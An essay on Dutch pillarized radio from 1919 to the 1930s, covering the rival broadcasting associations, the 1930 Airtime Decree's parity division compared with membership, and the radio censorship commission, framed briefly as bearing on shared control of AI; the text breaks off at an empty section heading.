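# Dutch pillarized broadcasting and the question of sharing control over AI

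## Dutch society and early radio, 1919–1928

Private membership associations, rather than a national broadcaster like the BBC, made the programmes on early Dutch radio. There was one each for Catholics, orthodox Protestants and socialists, a small one for liberal Protestants, and one that professed no creed. Dutch society was then divided into blocs, or pillars, and the historian Willem Melching, in *De omroepkwestie*, calls broadcasting the pillarized institution par excellence. In 1930 a government decree set each association's airtime, and versions of that arrangement have lasted into the 2020s. The Dutch system provides a long record of what happens when a state divides a powerful new medium among rival social groups, which bears on whether societies could share control of artificial intelligence in the same way.

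### What a pillar was

A pillar was a bloc of people who shared a religion or an ideology and ran their own party, unions, schools, newspapers and, from the 1920s, their own broadcaster. The usual count is four: Catholic, orthodox Protestant, socialist, and a looser liberal or neutral one. Pillarization, the organization of Dutch public life into these blocs, was strongest from about 1920 to the 1960s. The best-known account, the political scientist Arend Lijphart's *Verzuiling, pacificatie en kentering in de Nederlandse politiek* (1968), describes the leaders of each pillar as a close-knit group that stood apart from the leaders of the other three. Formal ties sometimes joined a pillar's party to its unions and its press, but Lijphart thought the informal ties between their boards mattered more.

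The Catholic historian L.J. Rogier drew up an ironic list of what pillarization meant in practice, which Dane quotes at length in *Nieuw zicht op de zuilen?*. An imaginary Catholic family around 1928, based on that list, might live as follows. The children go to a Catholic school and could stay in Catholic education up to university. Their father belongs to the Catholic union, since, according to the magazine Eurozine, no Catholic would join a socialist one. The family's newspaper, the mother's fashion magazines and the children's paper are all Catholic. On some evenings the family listens to the Catholic broadcaster, using the programme guide it publishes for its members. At the weekend the boys play sport in a Catholic club. If the family travels or insures the father's life, it uses Catholic organizations, and the parents vote for the Catholic party as a matter of discipline. Dane adds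 that, with the necessary changes, the list would also fit a socialist or orthodox Protestant household.

The liberal or neutral bloc fits the pattern least well. In 1930 G. van der Leeuw, later a minister of education, wrote that the country consisted of four peoples under one administration: the Roman, the "Christian", the socialist and the rest. He complained that the first three denied that the rest existed. Dane dates the first appearance of the word "pillar" in the press to February 1940. Before then, people criticized a national mentality of boxes and partitions. Historians still argue over whether the liberals, or even the socialists, ever formed a pillar in the full sense.

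### How the leaders settled disputes

Until 1917, Dutch politicians were divided over whether the state should fund religious schools as it did public ones, and over who should have the vote. The leaders of all the blocs settled both disputes in a single bargain that the Dutch call the Pacification. Every primary school, public or religious, would receive state money in proportion to its number of pupils, and the country would adopt general suffrage. Lijphart treats this bargain as the model for the half-century that followed.

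Lijphart was puzzled that such a divided country stayed so stable. He argued that its leaders kept to a set of unwritten rules, which ordinary voters did not need to share. In his account, these rules all rested on a business-like view of politics as serious work that had to produce results.

Each group's autonomy rested on what he called the agreement to disagree. Every bloc accepted that the others' convictions would last, and respected them even when it thought them wrong. In its pure form, this rule worked only for questions that could be postponed. In 1951, four parties that could not agree about New Guinea, then still under Dutch rule, put the subject "in the icebox" and went on governing together.

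Leaders divided whatever they could in proportion to the size of each bloc. This rule did not determine what the state should subsidize, but once it had been decided to subsidize hospitals, each bloc received money according to its size. Leaders filled mayors' posts and civil service jobs in roughly the same way. Lijphart includes airtime as an example, writing that the broadcasting associations received hours more or less according to their membership. That fits the Broadcasting Act of 1967 better than the decades before it. Melching points out that the 1930 shares did not change until then, regardless of how many people listened to each association.

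Lijphart's 1968 account of the veto is more cautious than the theory he later built on it. He compares Dutch practice with the "concurrent majority" of the American politician John C. Calhoun. When one bloc considered a matter vital, the others would not decide it without that bloc's consent or large concessions to it. He insists that this was not an absolute veto and that a minority could not block policy. When parliament took up the football pools in 1960 and 1964, the orthodox Protestants objected on principle. The other blocs had the votes to ignore them, but they limited the stakes and kept the top prize fairly low so that the Protestants could accept the result. By 1977, according to Wolff and Cordell's *Power sharing*, Lijphart had a general list of four features for divided societies that govern themselves this way: a grand coalition, autonomy for each segment, proportionality, and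 a minority veto.

Leaders at the top bargained in private, and the more important the issue, the higher the level at which they discussed it. They normally published their agreements but seldom negotiated in public, and the outcome was usually settled before a proposal reached the floor of parliament. Most national newspapers had ties to a pillar and also kept quiet. *Professor Lijphart en de Nederlandse politiek* (Fennema, 1976) sums up the less flattering half of the argument, that the structure needed a passive rank and file loyal to its own leaders.

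Melching objects that this account makes Dutch society look static, as if the blocs had finished forming in 1917 and only had to keep the peace afterwards. Using radio as his main example, he argues that the religious parties, which had a majority in parliament, spent another two decades pressuring or tempting everyone else to behave like a pillar.

### The first broadcasts

On 5 November 1919 Hanso Schotanus à Steringa Idzerda, an engineer who manufactured radio sets, advertised in the *Nieuwe Rotterdamsche Courant* that he would broadcast the following evening. He went on air at eight o'clock from his home in The Hague. *A Short History of the Dutch Broadcasting Policy* (2021) describes him as perhaps the first person in the world to broadcast programmes on a fixed schedule. He broadcast to sell his own sets. His signal carried across the North Sea, and the *Daily Mail* in London sponsored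 him for a time. But his appeals to listeners for money never covered the costs, and according to the same history he filed for bankruptcy in 1925.

The next broadcaster was the Nederlandsche Seintoestellen Fabriek (NSF), or Dutch Transmitter Factory, which dated from the First World War and made radio equipment for ships. In 1923 it started broadcasting popular music from the small town of Hilversum. According to the law professor Egbert Dommering in *The Dutch Audiovisual Landscape*, the electronics company Philips was a main sponsor and supplied the expensive transmitters free of charge. Philips did so because it expected good programmes to sell receivers, as Melching found in the company's archives.

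The Hilversumsche Draadlooze Omroep (HDO) made the programmes and used the NSF transmitter for free. Its driving force was Willem Vogt. Offshoreradio.info's *Demonstreren voor je eigen radiostation* (2023) recounts that he had stood guarantor for the 1923 venture. According to *Het Nederlandse omroepwezen in hoofdtrekken geschetst*, both the NSF factory and the HDO expected the government to build a national broadcaster around them.

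### Five associations

The government did not do this, because the religious and political groups wanted independence. Their leaders both wanted and distrusted radio. Charles Ruys de Beerenbrouck, a Catholic statesman who chaired several radio committees, warned that radio entered the family circle and could do a great deal of harm before anyone could prevent it. According to Melching, the obvious defences were to have one's own broadcaster and to censor the others strictly. Having its own broadcaster also gave each group a chance to win over outsiders.

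The orthodox Protestants were the first to organize. In 1924 Abraham van der Deure set up the Nederlandsche Christelijke Radio Vereeniging (NCRV), which held its first radio evening that year to put "the beautiful invention of radio" at the Lord's service. Father Lambertus Hendricus Perquin founded the Katholieke Radio Omroep (KRO) in 1925. Dommering describes the KRO as a response to the socialists, though Piët, in *Het Nederlands radio- en televisiebestel*, dates it to October 1925 and the socialist association to November. The socialist association, the Vereeniging van Arbeiders Radio Amateurs (VARA, the association of workers' radio amateurs), began among socialist hobbyists who built their own sets and had only loose ties with one another. It formally linked itself to the social democratic party in 1927.

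The liberal Protestants, who were liberal in theology more than in politics, followed in May 1926 with the Vrijzinnig Protestantse Radio Omroep (VPRO), although they opposed pillarization and would have preferred a national broadcaster. According to Sonneveld House's *Religious denominations in a cabinet*, they wanted only an occasional religious programme, not a whole evening. Vogt tried to bring them into the HDO as part of a single company that would represent every class and denomination, but only the VPRO was interested, because the other groups were too attached to having their own voice.

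The HDO then merged with a younger general association to form the Algemeene Vereeniging Radio Omroep (AVRO), in 1927 by most accounts and in 1928 by others. "Algemeen" means general, and the AVRO took no religious or political side. It claimed to be the only true national broadcaster, which the NCRV, the KRO and the VARA denied. It also claimed the whole history of Dutch radio by dating its own birth to Idzerda's first programme in November 1919.

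In 1927 all five associations paid for their programmes with members' contributions, although plans for a general listeners' fee already existed (offshoreradio.info, 2023). Programme guides brought in the rest of their income. The country introduced a listeners' fee only in 1941, under German occupation. An essay in the Dutch review De Gids argues that this funding had a political effect, because each association depended on what a fairly small following could afford, and that following often pushed it further into its own camp than it might otherwise have gone.

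### One transmitter, then two

In the mid-1920s, the NSF transmitter at Hilversum was the only one available to a group that wanted to reach the whole country. A second station would have cost about 100,000 guilders and needed a wavelength, which only the minister could license. The newcomers therefore rented time at Hilversum. The NCRV took a few evenings a week, the KRO took others, and the VARA and the VPRO also asked for regular hours.

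The HDO had been the transmitter's only user for little more than a year, and it resented having to share. Early in 1926 the factory's director, Dubois, rejected a demand that he stop renting to third parties, since he already had contracts with three associations. The HDO then proposed a second transmitter, on which it would have first claim, leaving the "sectarians" and the socialists to squabble among themselves at Hilversum. Anton Philips agreed, and in April 1926 he wrote to Dubois that there had to be two transmitters and that Dubois should, if necessary, adjust the cost estimates to make this possible.

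Both men had misjudged the politics. The NCRV and the KRO had applied jointly for the second wavelength, and on 11 September 1926 the minister, Van der Vegte of the orthodox Protestant Anti-Revolutionary Party (ARP), gave it to them. He reasoned that these associations were growing fast, came from distinct groups of the population and did not seek profit. The result was a stalemate, because the religious associations had a licence but no transmitter, while the HDO had plenty of airtime but too little support in the official radio commission to become the national broadcaster.

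Philips cared more about a quick legal settlement than about which broadcaster it worked with, and within weeks it changed sides. Dubois attended the NCRV's general meeting in October and reported that its membership was rising steadily and included four sitting cabinet ministers. In December the parties secretly agreed to form a new company, with half owned by Philips and half by the NCRV and KRO together. The two associations received their shares in exchange for the licence and hardly any cash. Philips supplied a complete transmitter as a loan, and as far as Melching could establish, the associations repaid only a limited part of it. The new station, at Huizen, went on the air on 22 October 1927.

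The Dutch National Archives describes the NSF as running Huizen commercially and renting it to the religious broadcasters. The letters Melching read suggest that the terms were much more lenient. His account relies largely on the company's papers, but they support what Vogt, who lost out in the affair, had already written in his memoirs. The standard history of the KRO omits the help from Philips.

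From then on only the NCRV and the KRO used Huizen, each with half the airtime. The HDO, the VARA and the VPRO stayed at Hilversum, where the HDO took over the hours that the NCRV and the KRO had given up. In February 1928 parliament revised the old telegraph and telephone law and, at the urging of the ARP member Van Dijk, required the minister to divide airtime "fairly". In Melching's view, possession of the second transmitter had by then made it clear enough what "fairly" meant. The Airtime Decree of 1930 set the shares in figures.

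### External and internal pluralism

The quarrel rested on two ideas of how a broadcasting system can do justice to a divided public. External pluralism secures diversity through several independent broadcasters, each with its own outlook, while internal pluralism secures it through balance within one broadcaster. A halfway position was a national broadcaster with hours set aside for the various creeds. The liberal Protestants favoured this, and for a long time the VARA would have settled for it too, until it saw more advantage in following the example of the NCRV and the KRO.

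Most European countries entrusted radio to a public body, either independent or state-controlled, and Dommering notes that owners of receivers paid for it through a yearly licence fee. The standard comparison is the BBC, which, according to the official Canon van Nederland, "aims to serve all of society".

Dommering gives three arguments for the Dutch alternative, the first of which is about control. The associations appoint their own managers regardless of who has a majority in parliament, so no government can capture the whole system by replacing the people at the top of one organization. This is a persuasive argument about preventing government takeover, but it is less relevant to how a group gets onto the air in the first place. In 1926 an orthodox Protestant minister awarded the second wavelength to an association whose members included four of his cabinet's ministers, and no rule about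 who appoints managers would have helped the HDO.

He also holds that political views come across more clearly. Each broadcaster can be openly partial because a rival will present the other side at another hour or on another channel, and he thinks this often works better than a central broadcaster's self-imposed objectivity. But a rival's reply only balances the bias for people who hear both sides, and a family that chose its evening programmes from the KRO's guide had little reason to listen to other broadcasters.

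His remaining argument is that competition between the associations improved their programmes. Listeners elsewhere had to take what a monopoly offered, whereas the Dutch could choose an association and pay for it, so broadcasting began as what he calls "a sort of club good", which members funded. He offers no evidence that programmes improved, and with two transmitters a listener had at most two Dutch programmes to choose from at any one time.

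Dommering writes that the principle suits political opinion, suits culture and education less, and does not suit entertainment at all, since there is little point in several organizations each producing light programmes for the same general public. The principle also depends on members who identify with their association, and fewer and fewer did in the television age after 1951.

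## The Airtime Decree of 1930

Before the Dutch government divided radio time among the associations, one of its commissions proposed a single national broadcaster that the associations would own jointly. The minister rejected the plan. He and his successor instead worked towards a decree that gave four associations equal shares of airtime, although one had more than twice as many members as any of the others.

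### The state commission's plan

In October 1925 the minister of Waterstaat (public works), who was then responsible for radio, set up a commission under former prime minister Ruys de Beerenbrouck. According to a notice from late 1925, *Radio en Algemeen Nederlandsch Verbond*, it was the government's second radio commission. Winkelman (1988), in *Inventaris van het archief van het Hoofdbestuur der Posterijen, Telegrafie en Telefonie*, a guide to the post office's radio papers, dates its report to July 1926 and its dissolution to January 1927.

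The commission wanted a general Dutch broadcaster in which each existing association would hold shares in proportion to its following among the population. This was a compromise between external and internal pluralism. Listeners would have had one broadcaster, as in Britain, but the organized groups of Dutch society would have owned it.

Van der Vegte, the orthodox Protestant minister who had given the second wavelength to the NCRV and the KRO, did not adopt the plan or support a proposed levy of ten guilders a year on owners of radio sets. According to *Zendtijdverdeling radio gehandhaafd*, a short account in the form of a news report, parliament followed his advice on 22 November and kept the existing division for the time being. The account gives no year, but it uses the general association's earlier name, ANRO, rather than AVRO, so the vote probably took place in 1927. The revised telegraph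 law of February 1928 did not revive the plan and left the minister to divide airtime "fairly".

The provisional division required the general association to give a little of its time at Hilversum to the VARA and the VPRO. The KRO and the NCRV were supposed to let the VPRO use the Huizen transmitter once a week. Melching describes the KRO and the NCRV as splitting that transmitter evenly and does not mention this condition.

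In December 1926 the Algemeen Nederlandsch Verbond (ANV), a private organization that promoted Dutch language and culture at home and abroad, formed a committee with members from the main religious and social groups. The committee unanimously called for one undivided national broadcaster that would give each outlook on life its due. The ANV sent this proposal to the government in 1927, but the government did not act on it.

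### The petition of 1929

The AVRO wanted a transmitter to itself. Melching describes how *De Telegraaf* and the *Algemeen Handelsblad* campaigned alongside it against the spirit of partitions, with very little result. The AVRO was rather isolated among the broadcasters. The other associations had formed a joint committee in 1927, and according to Hemels's *Der katholische Rundfunk im niederländischen Rundfunksystem von 1925 bis 1975*, the AVRO did not belong to it.

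On 18 May 1929 the AVRO's supporters handed Van der Vegte a petition with a reported 400,000 signatures. Winkelman describes it as a petition for the AVRO's survival and notes that the archive has kept only a small sample of the signatures. *Reymer publiceert fel omstreden Zendtijdbesluit*, another account in the form of a news report, states more specifically that the petition demanded a transmitter for the AVRO alone. The country had only two transmitters, so that meant half of all airtime.

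If the number is right, the petition had almost as many signatures as the five associations together had members a year later, so its support extended well beyond the AVRO's own membership. Signing was free, however, and nobody had asked the other side to sign anything.

Civil servants considered better ways of measuring what listeners wanted. Winkelman lists a note of February 1929 about counting the country's radio listeners, and letters from August and September of that year about a possible referendum, in which listeners would have voted on what kind of programmes they wanted and which organizations should provide them. The government eventually chose equal shares, which did not depend on any such figures.

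### How the decree divided the week

Van der Vegte's successor, P. Reymer of the Roman Catholic State Party, published the Airtime Decree on 15 May 1930. Hemels explains that the state had a reason to intervene because frequencies were scarce and neighbouring countries had an interest in how the Dutch used them. Supporters also argued that someone had to end the "chaos in the ether".

Reymer gave the AVRO, the KRO, the NCRV and the VARA 20% of airtime each. He reserved 5% for the VPRO and a few very small licence holders, and the remaining 15% for a general programme, which would go out every Monday from Hilversum and every Friday from Huizen. On the other days, the AVRO and the VARA shared Hilversum, while the KRO and the NCRV continued to share Huizen. According to Melching, the VPRO's regular slot was Friday evening at Hilversum.

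Two transmitters, each operating seven days a week, provided fourteen transmitter-days. The general programme took up two of these, or about 14%, close to the stated 15%. Assuming days of equal length, a 20% share came to 2.8 days a week, so the two large associations on each transmitter filled about five and a half of the six days that the general programme left free.

Hemels instead gives each of the four large associations a quarter of the airtime left after deducting 5% for the small ones, or 23.75% each. The two versions agree if the four associations also filled the general programme in equal parts, since a quarter of its 15% is 3.75%.

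Accounts of the general programme differ. Melching describes it as joint broadcasts on national holidays and says it hardly worked in practice. Winkelman's references to the decree's numbered points suggest a weekly programme instead. Point 3 covered the days the general programme aired, while points 4 and 6 covered airtime on royal holidays and the labour movement's feast days.

Point 10 of the decree let associations swap hours with the minister's approval, and Winkelman lists four folders of such requests between 1930 and 1940. From 1932, for example, the AVRO and the VPRO exchanged time so that the concerts from the Kurhaus could go on air.

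### Who gained and who lost

The decree halved the AVRO's airtime to 20%, so the AVRO had previously held about 40% of all airtime, or four-fifths of the hours at Hilversum. On this rough reconstruction, the VARA and the VPRO had at most 10% between them, apart from the VPRO's weekly slot at Huizen, and the KRO and the NCRV each had nearly 25%.

The VARA therefore gained most. In 1930 it had about as many members as the NCRV but less than half of the NCRV's airtime, and the decree gave the two equal airtime. The KRO and the NCRV gave up some hours, since Huizen now carried the general programme on Fridays, but they kept a transmitter that they did not share with the AVRO or the VARA. The VARA, the KRO and the NCRV were all satisfied with the result, according to *Reymer publiceert fel omstreden Zendtijdbesluit*, but in the spring of 1931 the VARA asked for changes to the decree.

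The AVRO complained that it had to give half its airtime to its great rival, the socialist VARA. By the reconstruction above, this was an exaggeration. The AVRO's share of airtime fell by about twenty percentage points. Roughly seven of those went to the Monday general programme, and most of the rest went to the VARA.

Losing the general programme may have hurt the AVRO as much as losing airtime. Reymer accepted that the country needed a general programme, but he gave the religious and socialist associations a part in making it, which undercut the AVRO's claim to be the national broadcaster.

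Many other groups received no airtime. Winkelman lists 31 folders of applications, dating from 1924 to 1940, that the government refused or the applicants withdrew, but does not specify which happened in each case. A Jewish radio broadcaster and the Jewish society Betsalel corresponded with the authorities from 1929 to 1937. Other applicants included a nationalist league, a rival workers' broadcaster, an association of spiritists, the promoters of Esperanto, the Christian Scientists, a housewives' association and, in 1939, the anglers' union. Dutch fascists and the National Socialist Movement applied from 1933.

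A few small bodies besides the VPRO had some airtime: the freethinkers, a humanitarian and idealist broadcaster, an adult-education broadcaster, an education fund for shipping, and the police. The liberal radio amateurs and the Freethinking Democratic League, a small party, had occasional slots. This division of airtime favoured groups that already had a large organization by the late 1920s. A minority without one had to share in the 5%, wait for an occasional slot, or rely on one of the four large associations to speak for it.

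### Did membership set airtime?

The figures for 1930 allow a test of Lijphart's remark that airtime roughly followed membership. Hemels gives membership as 180,000 for the AVRO, 80,000 for the KRO, 70,000 each for the NCRV and the VARA, and 9,000 for the VPRO, which adds up to 409,000.

Under strict proportionality, an association's share of airtime would equal its share of the members. The AVRO had 180 of every 409 members, or 44.0%. The decree set aside 15% of airtime for the general programme, so the AVRO would have received 44.0% of the remaining 85%, or 37.4% of all airtime. The same calculation gives the following rounded results for the other associations.

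| Association | Members, 1930 (thousands) | Share of members | Airtime in proportion to members | Airtime under the decree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVRO | 180 | 44.0% | 37.4% | 20% |
| KRO | 80 | 19.6% | 16.6% | 20% |
| NCRV | 70 | 17.1% | 14.5% | 20% |
| VARA | 70 | 17.1% | 14.5% | 20% |
| VPRO | 9 | 2.2% | 1.9% | up to 5% |
| Total | 409 | 100% | 85% | 85% |

The AVRO received little more than half the airtime it would have had in proportion to its membership, and every other association received more than its proportional share. Each 1% of airtime corresponded to 9,000 members for the AVRO, 4,000 for the KRO, and 3,500 each for the NCRV and the VARA. For the VPRO the figure was about 1,800, assuming it had the full 5%, though it had slightly less.

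The membership figures, which Hemels took from earlier publications, are not exact. The KRO was a foundation and legally had no members, so its figure counts sympathizers and people who paid a contribution. Errors of this kind would not change the conclusion. Even if the AVRO had had only 120,000 members, strict proportionality would have given it about 29%. For equal shares to be proportional, the AVRO would have needed to be about as small as the KRO.

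Airtime did not follow membership in the decade after the decree. Hemels gives the KRO 161,000 members in 1939, twice as many as in 1930, and the AVRO 197,000, an increase of less than a tenth. The KRO's share of the combined membership of the four large associations rose from 20% to 27%, and the AVRO's fell from 45% to 33%, but the airtime shares did not change. Membership moved closer to the equal division that the decree had laid down. Equal airtime may have helped the smaller associations recruit, although these figures cannot show that it did.

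Reymer therefore divided airtime by parity, which gives each recognized group the same amount whatever its size. A proportional division would not have met the AVRO's full demand either. The AVRO wanted its own transmitter, which would have given it half of all airtime, but it had 44% of the members. The arrangement it lost in 1930 had given it around 40% of airtime, fairly close to its proportional share.

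The same figures suggest how the state commission's national broadcaster might have worked if each association's votes had been proportional to its membership. No association would have had a majority. The AVRO could have outvoted the rest with any one of the KRO, the NCRV or the VARA, but not with the VPRO alone. The KRO, the NCRV and the VARA could have outvoted the AVRO only if all three voted together. However, the commission spoke of a following among the population rather than membership. A church could count its baptized members and a party its voters, whether or not they paid dues to a radio association, but a broadcaster without a creed had no obvious constituency to count.

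### The rally in The Hague

The decree came into force on 1 July 1930. Winkelman lists one folder of favourable reactions from that summer and five of unfavourable ones, including postcards and three folders of telegrams, all from July. People at the AVRO were furious. According to *'Godsdienstlasteraars' uit de ether geweerd*, a popular account, a clergyman who worked with the AVRO supposedly tore up a portrait of Reymer.

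After the lower house of parliament approved the decree, the AVRO's support group, De Vrije Luistervink ("the free listener"), petitioned Queen Wilhelmina. The group complained of bitterness among her people because the government had expropriated half of the general broadcaster's time for the sake of party politics that splintered national unity. *Dutch Radio Upheaval*, a November 1930 article in New Zealand's *Radio Record*, reports 460,000 signatures, all from people over eighteen.

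On Saturday 6 September the AVRO's supporters gathered on the Houtrust grounds in The Hague, many arriving in specially organized car convoys. *AVRO houdt massameeting tegen zendtijdbesluit* puts attendance at 130,000 or more in its text but at 300,000 in its photo caption. The *Radio Record* gives 140,000 and adds that the organizers had called for only 50,000. The two lower figures are close, so the crowd was probably about 130,000 to 140,000. According to the photo caption, De Bezem, a small fascist group, was recruiting members at the rally.

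The *Radio Record* sides with the AVRO and gets part of the story wrong. It presents the decree as a victory of three religious associations over the AVRO and the socialists, although the socialist VARA had gained the most airtime. It also claims that an unbroken series of religious lectures and services had replaced the AVRO's popular concerts. That cannot be a fair description, since most of the hours the AVRO lost went to the socialists and the general programme.

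The protest did not change the 20% shares. In February 1932 a member of parliament, Boon, was still questioning the government about how the decree had come about.

### The two arguments

The AVRO argued that radio could bring the blocs together, since Catholics, Protestants and socialists could all enjoy the same concert. In its view, a general broadcaster that offended nobody would strengthen the nation, while a government that gave airtime to churches and parties would divide the country further.

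The ANV, which had wanted a national broadcaster before the AVRO existed under that name, made a version of this argument in Neerlandia's *De verdeeling van den radiozendtijd in Nederland* (1930). It argued that people of every persuasion wanted good music, education and entertainment without propaganda. It proposed reserving one of the two transmitters for these programmes and dividing the other among all the associations that wanted to spread a religious or political message. The ANV argued that this would meet the legal requirement of fairness because the public would feel it to be fair. It also wanted parliament to ban political broadcasts, since politicians had plenty of other ways to reach the public. It thought Reymer had tried to please everyone and had deeply offended the great majority of the Dutch people. It did not explain how it knew what the majority thought, and the referendum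 that might have settled the question had not been held.

The religious associations replied that a broadcaster without a creed was not neutral. Father Perquin wanted a Catholic broadcaster partly to counteract ideas that might confuse Catholics, including what Hemels calls the neutral outlook on life. People who thought faith should shape education, reading and family life believed that an evening of radio without religion expressed a view of the world. They had made the same objection to public schools, and Melching describes the radio dispute as a repeat of the school struggle. The NCRV and the KRO concluded that only an organization made up of all the population groups could be called national.

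The socialists objected less to a national broadcaster than to the AVRO being that broadcaster. Hemels describes the AVRO as predominantly liberal, and the newspapers that supported it came from the same liberal circles. Socialists therefore had reason to suspect that a "general" broadcaster would represent the opinions of the better-off.

The liberal Protestants are perhaps the best evidence for this side of the argument. They wanted a national broadcaster, so they had good reason to side with the AVRO. Yet their own broadcaster, the VPRO, refused to regard the AVRO as representative of the nation.

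The argument against the AVRO's monopoly is convincing, but it does not lead directly to separate associations with their own hours. One broadcaster under the joint control of all the groups would also have met the objection. The ANV made this point in its 1927 article *Nationale omroep*. The NCRV and the KRO had applied for a licence to broadcast to the Dutch East Indies, and wanted a committee drawn proportionally from liberals, Catholics, orthodox Protestants and socialists to run the station. Only such a body, they wrote, could produce a truly national programme that stressed "what unites us as Dutch people". The ANV was delighted, and asked why the same reasoning should not apply in the Netherlands.

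The most likely reason is that the two associations already had Huizen at home. Under joint control they would have had to negotiate over programmes with people who disagreed with them about religion, whereas in their own hours they could decide for themselves. The general programme gives their preference some support. It was the one part of the week that the associations had to produce together, and according to Melching it hardly functioned. But the associations responsible for it had little to gain from its success.

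Belgium chose a middle course in 1930. According to Putseys's *Radiostrijd tussen de twee wereldoorlogen* (1986), the Belgian law created a public institute that had to be strictly impartial in its own work but also gave airtime to openly partisan associations. This was close to what the VPRO had wanted for the Netherlands. Melching writes that the VPRO officially continued to support a national broadcaster after 1930, while filling its modest share of weekly airtime.

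## Programmes and censorship in the 1930s

The Airtime Decree divided the hours among the associations, but the government kept the power to decide what they could broadcast. On 3 July 1930, seven weeks after the decree, a separate regulation provided for a commission to check every programme and speech in advance.

The main study of this check is *Radio onder restrictie* (1988) by the media historian Huub Wijfjes. It runs from January 1920, when the authorities first reprimanded Idzerda, to January 1941, when the censors approved their last lecture. *Emotionele prikkels*, a review of the book in the Dutch digital literature library (DBNL), accepts much of his account but doubts some of his explanations. De Kock's *De preutschheidszedemeesters* (2018) covers the subject from parliament's side and takes many of its facts from Wijfjes.

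### Warnings and a silenced broadcast, 1927–1929

Before 1930 ministers regularly objected to radio broadcasts, but according to de Kock they had no legal power to enforce their objections. In 1927 the VARA called for strikes and revolt. Van der Vegte, the minister responsible, wrote to the association that he did not want to infringe its freedom of speech but expected "a great measure of self-restraint" to avoid hurting the feelings of people who thought differently. The liberals supported him.

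For the 1929 election, the VARA wanted to put eighteen socialist candidates on the air and asked the AVRO to give up sixteen evenings. The AVRO instead asked the new Radio Council to ban politics from the radio during the campaign. The council opened hours when the transmitters had been silent and drew lots for quarter-hour slots, although the government had wanted a division that favoured the coalition parties.

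On 2 July, the day before the vote, the VARA took over all of the AVRO's hours. In return, the AVRO received 1,000 guilders and the VARA's time on Queen Wilhelmina's birthday. Willem Vliegen, one of the founders of Dutch social democracy, was due to speak on the evening of 2 July, which fell outside the hours for party broadcasts. At the request of the religious parties, Van der Vegte forbade him to talk about politics.

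A more drastic case followed on 29 September 1929, after Reymer had become minister. A small new association of freethinkers had rented some of the AVRO's time through the VARA. Its first broadcast criticized a speech by Benito Mussolini, the head of a friendly government, and attacked both him and the Pope. Halfway through, an official of the state post and telephone service cut off the transmission on Reymer's responsibility, and listeners heard nothing for three-quarters of an hour. Freethinkers and socialists held a protest meeting in The Hague a week later, but the government then tightened its control.

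Ministers worried most about offending foreign governments, which the VARA and other associations had done. A VARA speaker had backed a strike in England, a KRO speaker had attacked President Calles of Mexico, the NCRV had criticized the Soviet Union, and someone on the AVRO had spoken in favour of annexing Flanders.

### The control commission

The check was possible because most lawyers read article 7 of the constitution literally. It allowed people to publish thoughts or feelings through "the printing press" without prior permission, so on this reading it did not protect radio talks or films. A state board had been checking every film before release since 1928. George van den Bergh, a socialist lawyer and member of parliament, argued for a wider reading. He thought that radio, and perhaps one day television, might replace the press entirely, and that freedom of expression could then disappear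 if it covered only print.

The minister appointed the members of the new commission, the Radio-omroep Contrôle-commissie. De Kock counts four prominent politicians from the three main religious parties and two lawyers who belonged to no party. The chairman was J.Th. de Visser, a former minister of education (1931 photograph, DBNL). E.N. van Kleffens, who later became foreign minister, was also a member.

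The commission therefore had no socialist member. This made the VARA nervous, but Reymer replied that the commission did not need to represent every pillar because it would judge broadcasts objectively. A few weeks earlier he had given the four large associations equal airtime on the principle that no bloc should speak for the others, but he did not apply that principle to the commission, which decided what they could say.

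The commission had to approve texts before broadcast, and it could also call an association to account afterwards. According to Wijfjes, quoted by DBNL, broadcasters had to avoid anything that might provoke an emotional reaction, from coarse language and profanity to religious and political radicalism. De Kock writes that speakers could not criticize friendly heads of state or spread revolutionary propaganda, and that the associations could not insult or ridicule one another, the government, or people of other convictions. At first there were exceptions during elections, but these ended after 1933.

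Entertainment went through the same check. The VARA's comic character Ome Keesje ("Uncle Keesje") had to be careful what he said, and DBNL suggests that even the AVRO's popular variety show, the Bonte Dinsdagavondtrein, aired only when its makers could assume The Hague had no objection.

### The debate of October 1930

The Lower House debated the censorship on 23 and 30 October 1930. Reymer argued that people choose to buy a newspaper or a cinema ticket, whereas radio reaches unsuspecting families in their living rooms. Ruys de Beerenbrouck, by then prime minister again, had given the same warning, so this was probably the government's standard argument.

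Reymer had a point, because the AVRO and the VARA used the same transmitter on different days. A family that left its set tuned to Hilversum after an evening of AVRO concerts could hear a socialist the next day. But the programme guides told people who would be on the air, and a family that objected could switch off. De Kock notes that VARA listeners chose to listen to the social democrats.

The socialist leader Willem Albarda replied that people had predicted endless harm from a free press too, before the constitution guaranteed it in 1815, and that almost none of it had come about. Freedom of speech, he said, was "also the freedom to correct the bad word". The House rejected his motion to abolish radio censorship.

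Meyer Sluyser, a journalist and VARA commentator, wrote a booklet about the debate, *Donker Nederland* ("Dark Netherlands"). According to *Mass Media and Censorship I*, a catalogue of the International Institute of Social History (IISG) in Amsterdam, he thought the motion failed because the government and the majority feared the modern labour movement. Sluyser was hardly impartial, but his explanation fits de Kock's. In 1918 the socialist leader Pieter Jelles Troelstra had called on parliament to hand over power, and de Kock thinks the government still suspected his party of harbouring a revolutionary wing.

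The socialists had not always opposed supervision in principle. In March 1929 their member Asser Kleerekoper told the House that government supervision of opinions expressed through a public organ such as radio was inevitable. The cut-off broadcast that September and the appointment of a commission without socialists probably did much to harden the party's position.

The liberals had opposed film censorship for adults on principle. In 1923 their member Henrik Dresselhuys told the House that the state should not judge the "spiritual food" that grown people chose. They put up much less resistance to radio censorship, according to Wijfjes because they resented the division of airtime and above all the behaviour of the VARA. A review on DBNL calls his treatment of their position too brief. It also questions his claim that contemporaries took the censorship for granted, since his book reports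 protests from socialists and misgivings in the non-socialist press and at the other associations.

If Wijfjes is right about the liberals, the division of airtime made it easier for the state to control programmes. Supporters of the AVRO and the VARA had the most reason to resist a commission of religious politicians, but they were rivals for the same transmitter. The AVRO's supporters had just lost hours to the VARA and had little wish to defend it against the censor a few months later.

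### A day off the air

In January 1934 the VARA lost a day of broadcasting for observing five minutes of silence for Marinus van der Lubbe, a young Dutchman whom Germany had executed after a German court found him guilty of setting fire to the Reichstag. DBNL mentions the ban only in the caption to a drawing from the socialist newspaper *Het Volk* of 27 January 1934, which does not explain who imposed it or under which rule. The most likely one is the rule against offending friendly governments. The penalty may have come afterwards because silence has no script for a censor to read beforehand.

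The VARA returned to the air, but over the 1930s its programmes became steadily more moderate. Wijfjes describes a struggle inside the association that militant propagandists eventually lost to socialists who cared more about their own culture. He considers the censorship a crucial cause, though not the only one, and DBNL finds this plausible. All the associations also censored themselves to avoid clashes with the commission, so a count of its interventions understates its influence.

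### Communists and national socialists

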